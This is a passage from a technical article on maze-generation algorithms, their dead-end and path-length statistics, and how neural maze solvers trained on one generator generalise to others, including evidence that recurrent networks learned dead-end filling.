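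$$M=\begin{bmatrix} a&b&c&b\\ b&a&b&c\\ c&b&a&b\\ b&c&b&a \end{bmatrix},\qquad a=\tfrac12,\quad b=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi,\quad c=\tfrac2\pi-\tfrac12.$$

Its determinant is the probability that all four passages are open, about 3.61%. To find the probability that only one particular passage is open, Burton and Pemantle modify the rows for the three closed passages and take the determinant again, which gives $2/\pi^2 - 4/\pi^3$. Any of the four passages could be the open one, so multiplying by four gives the share of dead ends.

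There is a shorter route to all the shares at once. The matrix has eigenvalues $1$, $1-2/\pi$ (twice) and $4/\pi-1$. When $M$ is symmetric, as it is in this case, the number of open passages has the same distribution as the number of heads from independent coins, one per eigenvalue, with the eigenvalue as the chance of heads. The first coin always lands heads, because every cell has at least one opening. A dead end occurs when the other three land tails, with probability

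$$\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^2\left(2-\frac{4}{\pi}\right)=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right).$$

The other coin outcomes give 44.7% corridor cells, 22.2% three-way junctions and 3.6% four-way junctions. The determinants also show how corridor cells divide into straight cells (16.8% of all cells) and turns (27.9%), which the counting identity does not constrain.

The theorem covers uniform trees only. The shares for Kruskal's and DFS in the first table come from counting dead ends in generated mazes.

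### How path length grows with distance

Solution lengths are harder to compare than dead-end shares because they depend strongly on grid size. On a large grid, the length of a typical path between two cells is proportional to a power of the straight-line distance between them. The exponent would be 1 if paths were nearly straight and 2 if they filled the area around them.

In uniform mazes the exponent is exactly 5/4. A path in such a maze is a random walk with its loops erased, and Richard Kenyon proved the value for those walks in 2000. Wilson's algorithm builds each branch of a maze from the same kind of walk.

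The best values for minimal spanning trees, which Kruskal's and true Prim's produce, come from physicists who simulate them as models of disordered materials. Dobrin and Duxbury, in *Minimum spanning trees on random networks*, averaged over 2,000 trees on 401 by 401 grids and found an exponent of 1.22 ± 0.01. Sweeney and Middleton (2013), in *Minimal spanning trees at the percolation threshold*, report a more precise 1.216 ± 0.001 from grids of up to 2,048 by 2,048. They stop growing each tree once it wraps around the grid, which leaves out many cells, and they say it is unclear whether this affects the exponent. Dobrin and Duxbury used complete trees and got a consistent result, which suggests that any effect is small.

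The proved results are much weaker than the simulation results. *Scaling Limits for Minimal and Random Spanning Trees in Two Dimensions* (Aizenman, Burchard and colleagues, 1998) studies both kinds of tree as the grid becomes infinitely fine. For minimal trees, it shows only that the paths have a fractal dimension, the counterpart of the exponent, strictly between 1 and 2. *The scaling limits of the Minimal Spanning Tree and Invasion Percolation* (2013) lowers the upper limit to a constant that is provably below 7/4 and, according to simulations, close to 1.65. *Theory of minimum spanning trees II* (2009) instead calculates the dimension by starting from six-dimensional grids and working down. The first step gives 1.86 in five dimensions, which matches the simulations, but 1.43 in two, which is much too high for mazes.

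The two exponents are so close that path length is a poor way to tell Wilson's mazes from Kruskal's. When the distance grows tenfold, the typical path becomes about 17.8 times as long in a uniform maze (Wilson's) and 16.6 times as long in a minimal one (Kruskal's). Individual solutions vary in length by much more than this difference.

The exponents also show that the percentages in the first table hold only for their grid size. If path length grows as $n^{5/4}$ on an $n$-by-$n$ grid, the path's share of the cells shrinks as $n^{-3/4}$. Scaling Wilson's 4.5% from a 100-by-100 grid down to a 15-by-15 grid gives roughly 19%, or 42 of the 225 cells. For Kruskal's the result is about 41 cells, and the shortest possible path has 29. These figures are rough because a power law for large grids may not be accurate on such a small one.

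DFS seems to have no comparable exponent. Buck measured the longest path in each maze instead of the path between corners. The longest path covered half the cells on average in DFS mazes and less than 10% in his simplified Prim's mazes.

### Two programs called "true Prim's"

In the first table, true Prim's has almost the same share of dead ends as Wilson's. But in Buck's measurements, around 30% of cells are dead ends with Wilson's, and "true Prim's" makes about 50% more, which would be around 45%. He ran each algorithm many times on a fixed grid, so chance can't account for a gap of that size.

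This happens because Buck's code puts a random weight on each *cell*, whereas Prim's algorithm puts one on each *passage*. Buck describes the result as "still slightly modified". His program keeps a list of active cells, starting with just the first cell. At every step it takes the active cell with the lowest weight and opens a passage from it to an unvisited neighbour, which then joins the list. A cell leaves the list when it has no unvisited neighbours.

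Under this rule, a cell with a low weight stays at the front of the queue, and the program keeps opening passages from it until all its neighbours are in the maze, unless a cell with a lower weight joins the queue first. This creates many junctions. The program gets to cells with high weights later, when it has often already reached their neighbours from elsewhere, so these cells are left as dead ends. When the weights belong to passages instead, a low weight on one passage out of a cell does not lower the weights of the cell's other passages.

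The effect can be calculated exactly on the 2-by-3 grid from the previous section. Suppose the program starts from a random cell, all six costs differ, and it chooses at random when a cell has several unvisited neighbours. Over all possible orders of the costs, its mazes average 979/360 dead ends, or about 2.72. The average is 18/7, or about 2.57, for true Prim's and 2.53 for Wilson's. The grid is too small for a gap of 50%, but the three algorithms rank in the same order as in Buck's measurements.

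Buck's count of dead ends suggests that cell weights and passage weights give different mazes, though he calls them "very similar" and they may look it. With passage weights, Prim's algorithm gives the same mazes as Kruskal's, and about 30% of their cells are dead ends. The two sets of measurements don't contradict each other, because they describe different algorithms.

"Simplified Prim's" is just as ambiguous. The version in the first table picks a random passage that leads out of the carved region. Buck's version picks a random active cell and then one of its unvisited neighbours. A cell with three unvisited neighbours has three chances of selection under the first rule and one under the second. A dataset labelled "Prim's" could therefore have 30%, 36% or 45% dead ends, and two datasets with that label may differ more than Wilson's and Kruskal's mazes do.

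### How many mazes does a test need?

Someone with a pile of 15-by-15 mazes could try to identify the algorithm that made them by counting dead ends. Based on the percentages in the first table, the average should be about 22 per maze for DFS, 65 for Wilson's and 68 for Kruskal's. Individual mazes vary around these averages, so the number of mazes needed to tell two algorithms apart depends on how large that variation is compared with the difference between their averages.

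Call the two candidate generators 0 and 1. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be their mean numbers of dead ends, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ the standard deviations from maze to maze. Averaging over $m$ mazes divides the standard deviations by $\sqrt{m}$. A cut-off between the two means then keeps both kinds of mistake rare if

$$m \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sigma_0+z_\beta\sigma_1}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\right)^2.$$

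The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on how often the tester will accept each kind of mistake. Both are 1.645 if the limit for each is 5%. *Transfer Current and Pattern Fields in Spanning Trees* (Kassel and Wu, 2013) proved that counts of local patterns in large uniform trees follow a bell curve, which justifies the formula for Wilson's algorithm. The bell curve is an assumption for the other generators.

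If each cell became a dead end independently with probability $d$, the standard deviation of the number of dead ends would be $\sqrt{225\,d(1-d)}$, which is 4.5 for DFS and about 6.8 for both Wilson's and Kruskal's. Cells are not independent, so these values are rough estimates, and a tester with access to the generators would do better to measure the spread directly.

For DFS against Wilson's, the formula gives

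$$\left(\frac{1.645\,(4.5+6.8)}{65-22}\right)^2 \approx 0.19,$$

so one maze is enough.

Distinguishing Wilson's from Kruskal's takes about 57 mazes if the means are 65 and 68. But this number is very sensitive to rounding, and the first table rounds to whole percentages. Using the exact 29.45% for Wilson's instead of 29% raises its mean to 66.3. With the mean for Kruskal's left unrounded at 67.5, the gap shrinks to 1.2 and the number of mazes needed rises to about 350. The 30% for Kruskal's is also rounded, so the true number could be lower or much higher. A tester can generate a few thousand mazes with each algorithm to estimate the gap before relying on it. If the means are unknown and the tester is comparing two sets of mazes, each set needs about twice as many as the formula gives.

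Fewer mazes are needed if each one is larger. The gap between the means grows in proportion to the number of cells in a maze, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the requirement is roughly a fixed total number of cells across all the mazes. One 40-by-40 maze provides about as much evidence as seven 15-by-15 mazes.

The exact shares apply to cells far from the edge, but 56 of the 225 cells on a 15-by-15 grid are on the edge and have fewer neighbours. According to the current method, the chance of being a dead end in a uniform maze rises to $9/4 - 6/\pi$, about 34%, for an edge cell away from the corners, and to about 60% for a corner cell. It falls to about 25% in the next row inward, because those cells take up some of the passages that the edge cells lack. The increases and decreases largely cancel, and Wilson's still averages about 66 dead ends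 per maze. A test that covers only part of the maze, or pools mazes of different sizes, has to allow for these edge effects.

The positions of dead ends can be much more revealing than their number. In a DFS maze, two dead ends are never neighbours unless one of them is the cell where the search started. In a large uniform maze, the determinant formula gives a probability of about 9.3% that two neighbouring cells are both dead ends. A 15-by-15 grid has 420 pairs of neighbouring cells, so a maze from Wilson's algorithm should contain roughly 40 pairs of neighbouring dead ends. If a maze has two such pairs with no cell in common, DFS did not make it.

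## What happens when a solver trained on one generator meets another?

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete cross-generator test on mazes so far. A model trained only on Wilson's mazes solved Kruskal's mazes about as well as Wilson's, but it solved far fewer DFS mazes and none from two generators that allow loops. These scores are consistent with a model that depends on its generator's signature, though much of the drop on DFS mazes may only mean that they are harder, since their solutions are longer.

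### Five generators on one grid

Every maze is a 30-by-30 grid of squares, each either free or a wall. For Wilson's, Kruskal's and DFS, the program makes a 15-by-15 perfect maze, gives every cell and every opening a free square, and makes the rest walls. The fourth generator, Drunkard's Walk, starts with all walls and frees squares along a random walk until enough are free. The fifth, from the earlier Searchformer project, turns a random 30–50% of the squares into walls and discards any grid that is unsolvable or too easy.

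The model is a transformer with about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch to predict text one token (here a word or a number) at a time. Its input lists the start, the goal and every wall. It outputs a trace of the search algorithm A*, followed by a plan, which is a list of squares from start to goal. A* scores each square it finds by adding the number of steps taken from the start and the distance left to the goal, ignoring walls, and it always explores the square with the lowest score next. The trace has one entry for when A* finds a square and another for when A* explores it. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal by legal moves, even if it isn't the shortest.

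Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model on 500,000 mazes from one generator and tested it on 1,000 from each of the five. They mainly wanted to know whether the content of the traces matters, so they also trained models on "swapped" traces from other mazes, and one model on plans alone. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson's | Kruskal's | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
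|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's | correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson's | swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Wilson's | none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The high scores on Kruskal's mazes are expected, since those mazes are so similar to Wilson's. The scores provide little evidence about whether the model depends on its generator, because a model that relied on a regularity common to both kinds of maze would score just as well.

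Loops may explain the zeros, but the grids differ in other ways too. A 15-by-15 perfect maze has 225 cells and 224 openings, so it always has 449 free squares and 451 walls. The grids with random walls have at most 450 walls. Every training input for the Wilson-trained model therefore had the same number of walls. The cells of its mazes were also always on every second square of every second row. A model could rely on either regularity without making any mistakes in training. Tests that add loops to otherwise similar mazes help narrow down the cause.

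Transfer in the other direction works much better. The model trained on random walls solves 40.8% of Wilson's mazes. A method that finds a route through a grid with loops should also work in a grid without them, but the reverse need not hold.

That model even did better on Drunkard's Walk, which it had never seen, than on its own generator (62.1% against 56.2%). The gap is not very reliable. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting parameters, the scores were 66.3% and 64.9%, so the score on its own generator changed by more than the original gap. But all three models trained with swapped traces on random walls also did better on Drunkard's Walk. Its mazes are probably just easier, since they have open areas with many routes, and any legal route counts. Results from Qwen3-8B, a general language model, support this, since before any training on these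 mazes it solved 14.5% from Drunkard's Walk and less than 2% from each of the others.

### Are DFS mazes unfamiliar, or just harder?

The fall from 79.9% to 54.0% on DFS mazes is the most interesting result in the table, because they are perfect mazes with the same number of walls in the same layout as Wilson's mazes. The model may rely on the many junctions and short dead ends of Wilson's mazes, or the longer solutions of DFS mazes may be difficult for any model. Longer solutions also lead to long traces, because A* has to explore every square whose total is lower than the length of the solution.

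Valmeekam and colleagues measured the effect of length without changing the generator. They trained a separate model on 50,000 Wilson's mazes with traces spread evenly between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces.

| Trace length (tokens) | Correct plans (%) | Valid traces among correct plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8 | 87.9 |
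| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

So length alone can cause a much bigger drop than the one on DFS mazes. The longest traces are close to the maximum of about 4,490 tokens for a perfect maze on this grid, since each of the 449 free squares can add at most two entries of five tokens. In the last row, A* therefore explores roughly nine-tenths of the maze or more.

Length would account for the whole drop on DFS mazes if about half of them had traces over 3,500 tokens. That share seems plausible, but Valmeekam and colleagues do not report it. The main model's score on DFS mazes is 68% of its score on Wilson's, and the estimate assumes that long traces reduce its score by the same proportion as in the length test, where the average for the two long groups is 38% of the score on familiar lengths. The main model may cope better with long traces because it trained on Wilson's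 mazes of every length, in which case the share would have to be higher.

The models trained on random walls provide another check, because neither Wilson's mazes nor DFS mazes are familiar to them. With correct traces, their score also falls, from 40.8% on Wilson's mazes to 19.9% on DFS mazes. Their odds of success (successes per failure) fall by a factor of 2.8, compared with 3.4 for the Wilson-trained model. This suggests that most of the Wilson-trained model's drop is due to DFS mazes being harder. It isn't conclusive, because DFS mazes might also look less like random walls than Wilson's mazes do.

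### What a length-matched test would show

A direct test would compare the two kinds of maze at equal trace lengths. Let $a_W(\ell)$ and $a_D(\ell)$ be the model's accuracy on Wilson's and DFS mazes with traces of length $\ell$, and let $p_W(\ell)$ and $p_D(\ell)$ be the shares of mazes with that length. The difference between the overall scores is then

$$A_W-A_D=\sum_\ell \big[p_W(\ell)-p_D(\ell)\big]\,a_W(\ell)+\sum_\ell p_D(\ell)\,\big[a_W(\ell)-a_D(\ell)\big].$$

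The first sum is the drop in performance due to the longer traces in DFS mazes, and the second is the drop that remains when trace lengths are equal. If the second sum were close to zero, we would not need to suppose that the model relies on Wilson's texture. If it were large, something other than trace length would have to be responsible. The experimenter should also match the length of the solution path, since two mazes can have traces of the same length but solution paths of different lengths.

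The test would take little work, because Valmeekam and colleagues choose the start and goal after making the maze and could pick pairs that give the same lengths in both kinds of maze. Still, nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The closest test of this is in *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026), which kept the generator fixed and grouped its mazes by the length of the longest corridor on the solution path. It used masked diffusion models, which can fill in the parts of an answer in any order and normally start with those they predict most confidently. The models had to label each open square of a perfect maze as on or off the solution path. With standard training, accuracy fell from 99.3% on mazes whose longest corridor had at least 4 squares to 93.0% on those where it had at least 60. With a training method that gives extra weight to apparently easy squares, it fell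 from 90.3% to 56.0%.

According to Kim and No, a small window inside a long corridor shows neither end, so a piece of the solution looks like any other passage. A model that relies on such windows does well until the corridors get long. When Kim and No made the same models fill in dead ends first and work inward, the models solved all the mazes in the longest group.

This result makes the two explanations of the DFS drop harder to separate. DFS mazes are mostly corridor, so long corridors are part of what makes them hard. But short corridors are also a regularity of Wilson's mazes, and a model that judges by small windows relies on that regularity. In a length-matched test, this reliance would count as dependence on the generator only if the drop remained at equal path lengths. Testing whether corridors in particular were responsible would require varying corridor length while keeping path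 length fixed, which Kim and No did not do.

The table also lacks a model trained on DFS mazes. If such a model scored around 80% on them, unfamiliarity would explain much of the Wilson-trained model's drop, but if it scored around 54%, difficulty alone could explain it. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on DFS mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Ordinary next-token training reached only 18.8%, while training to predict arbitrary missing parts of the path reached 93.8%. So a transformer can learn long DFS paths, but how well it does depends heavily on the training method. Nolte and colleagues used separate models for DFS mazes and random walls, and did not test either on the other kind.

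### More training on Wilson's mazes helps on DFS

Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes from the same generator as before. For each maze, the model produced 16 answers, and training made the correct ones more likely. The models trained on Wilson's mazes saw no DFS mazes at this stage either, but their DFS scores rose:

| Traces in earlier training | Wilson's, before | Wilson's, after | DFS, before | DFS, after |
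|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 54.0 | 62.4 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 52.6 | 81.9 |

Rewarding models for solving Wilson's mazes can't penalise a rule that works on all of them, so there is no obvious reason why this training would have made the models less dependent on the texture of those mazes. More likely, the models became more reliable at a skill that both kinds of maze require.

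But greater reliability does not seem to explain everything. If each step of a solution has the same chance of going wrong in both kinds of maze, and a DFS maze takes $k$ times as many steps, then the DFS and Wilson's scores should satisfy $A_D=A_W^{\,k}$. For the model with swapped traces, the scores before reinforcement learning give $k\approx3.5$. After reinforcement learning, its score of 99.5% on Wilson's predicts 98% on DFS, well above the actual 81.9%. The model with correct traces scores 62.4%, also below its predicted 74%. Some DFS mazes may have longer solutions than almost any of Wilson's, or the models may depend on texture after all, but this simple calculation can't distinguish between these explanations.

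The same training barely improved performance on the mazes with loops. The model with correct traces still solved none, and the one with swapped traces solved 14.4% of the Drunkard's Walk mazes, up from 11.7%.

A larger model pretrained on general text nearly closed the DFS gap when it wrote out its search. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson's mazes with correct traces written in English, and it solved 100% of Wilson's mazes and 99.3% of DFS mazes. Without traces, it solved 99.7% and 78.2%. Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included mazes, as the researchers note, so these results don't show what a new model would learn from Wilson's mazes. Even with traces, it solved only 53.4% of the Drunkard's Walk mazes and 6.0% of those with random walls.

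### Trace length follows difficulty only at home

Developers often take a longer reasoning trace as a sign that a model is working harder on a harder problem. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* by comparing the lengths of the Wilson-trained model's traces with those of the real A* traces. The lengths were correlated on new Wilson's mazes but not on grids with random walls. Valmeekam and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.98 for Wilson's mazes and 0.02 for random walls.

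Palod and colleagues also tried 100 grids with no obstacles except a border wall four squares thick. These need hardly any search, but the model solved only five of them, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. They conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how difficult it is.

There is good evidence that trace length is a poor measure of difficulty on unfamiliar mazes, but the evidence is less informative about what the model does on familiar ones. On Wilson's mazes, 97.7% of the model's correct plans come with a valid A* trace, which has to be about as long as the real one. The high correlation there could simply mean that the model copies A* well. On random walls the model solves nothing, so the low correlation comes entirely from failed attempts. DFS mazes would be more informative because the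 model solves about half of them, but neither paper gives a separate correlation for them.

### Other models, and other kinds of change

The clearest success on an unseen generator comes from a much smaller network. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained a 256,000-parameter network on 1,000 mazes from the Maze-Hard benchmark. The network repeatedly applies one learned update rule to every square. It found a shortest path in 94.2% of new Maze-Hard mazes and, with no further training, in 99.4% of 1,000 mazes from a Prim-style generator.

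So a solver trained on one generator does not always collapse on another. But Maze-Hard mazes can have several shortest paths, which means they contain loops, and this test moves from them to a generator that normally makes mazes without loops. Valmeekam and colleagues' models also transferred better in this direction. In addition, many Prim-style programs make mazes with unusually direct solutions, and Spitznagel and Keuper did not match path lengths, so the higher score may again come from easier mazes.

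Most other recent studies vary something besides the algorithm that builds the maze. In *Reasoning via Video* (2025), a video model fine-tuned on one visual style or type of maze also improved on others, including three-dimensional ones. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained video models only on easy mazes and tested them on hard ones. Scores fell from 40.1% to 6.0% for a model trained on example solutions and from 97.0% to 57.2% for one trained by reinforcement learning. Both drops were within one type of maze, so they are further evidence that difficulty alone can cause large drops. *MMGR* (2025) tested image and video generators with no maze training on both DFS and Wilson's mazes, but the best solved only 9.17%, which leaves little room to compare the two algorithms. *TACIT* (2026), which trained an image model to solve mazes, lists other generation algorithms as future work.

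Large vision-language models might do worse on DFS mazes because the paths are long, even if the models don't depend on any generator. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze images and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. Both turned the image into a text grid and listed possible paths step by step, and they gave up when a path was too long for their token budget. Long paths hurt some models more than others. *LoopFit* (2026) trained two image models from the same starting point on the same 30,000 mazes and tested them on 384 mazes with long paths. The model that processes its input four times per step solved 366, and the one that processes it once solved 165.

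Mazes with loops bring a further problem, because the program that produces the training answers adds its own regularity. When a maze has several shortest paths, this program picks one by a fixed tie-breaking rule, and many benchmarks accept only that path. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports the effect of this rule on Maze-Hard. An earlier project had enlarged the training set by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its solution. The transformed paths were still the shortest, but they no longer followed the tie-breaking rule, and training on them cut a small recursive network's score from 84.6% to 11.7%. Recomputing each path with the original rule raised the score to 94.5%.

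A model that finds shortest paths but breaks ties differently can therefore score low on such a benchmark. Nolte and colleagues found examples of this among their model's "errors" on random walls. A cross-generator test on mazes with loops should accept any shortest path, as Spitznagel and Keuper's does, or it may count a change of tie-breaking rule as a failure to solve the maze.

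## What rule does a network learn when every training maze is free of loops?

At least one network learned a rule very close to dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until only the solution remains. Dead-end filling solves every loop-free maze but fails on every maze with a loop, where the network gives almost exactly the same wrong answers. The network also fails on some loop-free mazes that dead-end filling would solve. These mazes lack a second regularity of the training data, which the dataset's documentation does not mention.

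Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) report these results in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They retested two networks from earlier projects, calling them DT-Net and PI-Net. Each has about 780,000 parameters, takes a picture of a maze and labels every pixel as on or off the solution path.

### The training mazes

Both networks learned from the same 50,000 DFS mazes, from a collection that Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) describe in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*. Sizes in this collection count walls as well as cells, so a 9-by-9 maze has 5 by 5 cells and a 99-by-99 maze has 50 by 50.

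The target is the shortest path from start to goal. Because the mazes have no loops, this is also the only path, and it is what remains after filling the dead ends. All three rules give the same pixels in every training picture, so training the network to match those pixels can't favour one rule over the others.

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that their program chooses the start and goal at random, but according to Knutson and colleagues, the start is always a dead end. Most cells in a maze made by depth-first search are not dead ends, so this can't be chance. The program may use the cell where its search began as the start, and that cell is always a dead end.

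### Success on larger mazes

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced DT-Net, which applies one block of convolutional layers repeatedly. Each pass updates every pixel's values from those of nearby pixels. The block also receives the original picture at every pass, so the maze information isn't lost in later passes. Training used at most 30 passes, but a test can use thousands.

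*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) introduced PI-Net, which searches for an internal state that its block leaves unchanged. Its training encourages path independence, which means reaching the same final state from any initial state. For example, repeatedly replacing $x$ with $(x+1)/2$ leads to 1 from any starting number, whereas repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number.

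Bansal and colleagues found that DT-Net solved about 97% of 59-by-59 mazes and 74% of 201-by-201 mazes. In most of its failures at the larger size, only one pixel was wrong. They concluded that the network had learned a scalable algorithm. Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net and PI-Net on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes up to 99 by 99. DT-Net solved all of them when it ran for 3,000 passes. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59 by 59 but did worse on larger mazes.

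Settling into a fixed state doesn't explain DT-Net's success. Bansal and colleagues also observed that the network seemed to settle, but Knutson and colleagues found that on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 by 59, its internal state kept alternating between two points. PI-Net always settled, yet it solved fewer of the large mazes.

These tests change only the size of the maze, and researchers still use the benchmark this way. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a new training method and defines a harder problem as one whose shortest solution is longer.

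### How dead-end filling works

In each round, dead-end filling fills every cell that has only one open neighbour left, except the start and the goal. Here is the four-by-four maze from the first section, with each filled cell numbered by the round in which it was filled.

```
+---+---+---+---+
| S   o   3   2 |
+---+   +---+   +
| 3   o   o | 1 |
+   +---+   +---+
| 2 | 3   o   o |
+   +   +---+   +
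| 1 | 2   1 | G |
+---+---+---+---+
```

The cells marked 1 are dead ends at the start. Filling them turns the cells marked 2 into dead ends, and filling those does the same to the cells marked 3. After that, each former junction has only two open neighbours, so the method stops. The seven cells left are the solution path.

One reason this method works on every perfect maze is that it never fills a cell on the solution path. Each path cell between the start and the goal has an open neighbour on either side along the path, and it can become a dead end only after the method fills one of them. Those neighbours are also on the path or at its ends, so no cell on the path can be the first to be filled.

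Second, the method removes every cell off the path. Removing a dead end from a tree leaves a smaller tree, and any tree with two or more cells has at least two dead ends. The method stops only when no cell except the start and goal is a dead end, so those two must be the only dead ends left. The identity $D = 2 + J_3 + 2J_4$ then rules out junctions, so the remaining cells form a single corridor from start to goal.

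Each step depends only on a cell and its neighbours, so the same step works on a maze of any size, and a larger maze needs more rounds. A network that repeats one local operation is well suited to this, which may be why DT-Net can solve such large mazes when it runs for longer.

The second reason fails if the maze has a loop. Suppose someone opens the wall above the third cell of the bottom row:

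```
+---+---+---+---+
| S   o   3   2 |
+---+   +---+   +
| 3   o   o | 1 |
+   +---+   +---+
| 2 | x   o   o |
+   +   +   +   +
| 1 | x   x | G |
+---+---+---+---+
```

The cells marked x now form a loop with one cell of the solution path. None of them is a dead end, so the method keeps them all in its answer, even though the loop doesn't help get from S to G. If a loop creates two routes to the goal, the method keeps both. The maze website Astrolog lists a separate method, the cul-de-sac filler, for loops that lead nowhere.

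### The same mistakes on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues added loops by percolation, using the maze library by Ivanitskiy and colleagues. After DFS has made a perfect maze, the program opens each remaining wall with probability $p$. Each opened wall creates a loop, and a single loop is enough to make dead-end filling give a wrong answer. Dead-end filling therefore solves a share $(1-p)^w$ of mazes with $w$ remaining walls. A 9-by-9 maze has 16 such walls and a 29-by-29 maze has 196.

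| Percolation $p$ | Solved by dead-end filling, 9 by 9 | Solved by dead-end filling, 29 by 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 19% | about 0% |

DT-Net's accuracy also falls rapidly as $p$ rises above zero, and running it for more than 30 passes doesn't change its answers. Dead-end filling would behave the same way, since it has nothing left to do once the dead ends are gone. PI-Net's accuracy falls almost identically. The test accepts any shortest path, so the tie-breaking problem from the previous section can't explain these drops.

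Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net and dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation levels. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of them, including mazes where both were wrong. Agreement on mazes without loops is weak evidence that DT-Net learned dead-end filling, because any correct solver would match it there. But on mazes with loops, a correct solver would never match it. If half of the test mazes had loops, DT-Net differed from dead-end filling on at most 2.4% of those.

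PI-Net's output rarely matched that of dead-end filling exactly. It often looked like the same solution with some segments missing, so PI-Net may have learned a rougher version of the same rule.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work from 2023, shows the output of a network with DT-Net's design after each of 40 passes on a 33-by-33 maze. The network seems to mark the dead ends first and then work back along the corridors, pausing at each junction until only one branch is left. This is one person's reading of one maze, but *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a similar process in a recurrent maze network.

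### A start cell with several openings

Dead-end filling works the same way no matter how many openings the start has. It never fills the start, and it removes wrong branches there as it does at any other junction. If DT-Net simply ran this algorithm, it would still solve every perfect maze whose start was not a dead end.

DT-Net and PI-Net both solved every 9-by-9 maze that started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues let the start be almost any cell, DT-Net's accuracy fell to 0.72 and PI-Net's to 0.94. Running the networks for more passes didn't help. With 100 mazes per test, DT-Net's score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. PI-Net's drop is only six mazes, so its true size is less certain.

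These scores slightly understate the problem, because some randomly chosen starts are still dead ends. If 10–20% of cells are dead ends, which seems likely on such a small grid, and DT-Net still solves every maze that starts at one, its accuracy on the other mazes is about 65–69%.

DT-Net must therefore use some other rule that nearly always gives the same answers as dead-end filling when the start is a dead end. This is stronger evidence that a network uses a regularity than the drop on DFS mazes in the previous section, because those mazes might just have been harder. Difficulty can't explain this result, since DT-Net solves 99-by-99 mazes with much longer solutions.

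What might the network be doing at the start? In training, the start has a single open neighbour, which is always on the solution path. A network could learn to mark that neighbour without checking where it leads, and would then mark wrong branches when the start has several openings. Three observations fit this guess:

- Accuracy falls as the number of openings at the start rises.
- The share of failures stays about the same as the mazes get larger, as one would expect if the trouble is near the start.
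- In the examples that Knutson and colleagues show, the mistakes are often in the start cell or right next to it.

But they see no clear pattern across all the failures, and some answers lack large parts of the correct path. DT-Net also solves most of these mazes, so the guess can explain at most some of the errors.

Swapping the start and goal markers would be a good way to isolate the cause because, as Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the correct answer. If a maze's start has several openings and its goal is a dead end, the swap restores the training regularity without changing any walls. A network that solved such mazes only after the swap must be relying on the start marker's position. Knutson and colleagues do not report this comparison.

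An earlier experiment also suggests that DT-Net does more than fill dead ends. Bansal and colleagues ran a network of this design on one maze for 50 passes, then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. The network still recovered the solution to the first maze. Plain dead-end filling could not do this, because it never reopens a cell it has filled.

### Training with some loops

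One remedy is to include loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes with percolation levels from 0 to 0.99. They reused DT-Net's design but replaced PI-Net with a simpler network, IT-Net, because PI-Net's code was hard to adapt for training. They tested the networks on 1,000 mazes for each combination of size and percolation.

Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. By the formula above, about 15% of 9-by-9 mazes have a loop at that setting, or roughly 15,000 of the 100,000 mazes Knutson and colleagues generated for training and validation. They attribute the gain to a "tiny fraction" of mazes with loops, but the result doesn't show that a few such mazes would be enough.

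The new networks were also worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when trained without loops, but did worse on them as training percolation rose. Overall accuracy could still improve because most test mazes had loops, and the old rule always fails on those.

Loops may cause the decline by making the problem less local. Dead-end filling only has to record whether each cell is filled, but a network choosing between two ways around a loop has to compare their lengths. No path on a 5 by 5 grid takes more than 24 steps, and a comparison that works at those lengths may fail at longer ones. Larger mazes also contain more loops at the same percolation level, so some of the drop on mazes with loops may come from the number of loops rather than the size of the maze.

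The networks trained on percolated mazes gave less consistent answers, and Knutson and colleagues couldn't match them to any known algorithm. They suggest the jump in accuracy might mean DT-Net had switched to a different kind of algorithm, but they have no direct evidence of one.

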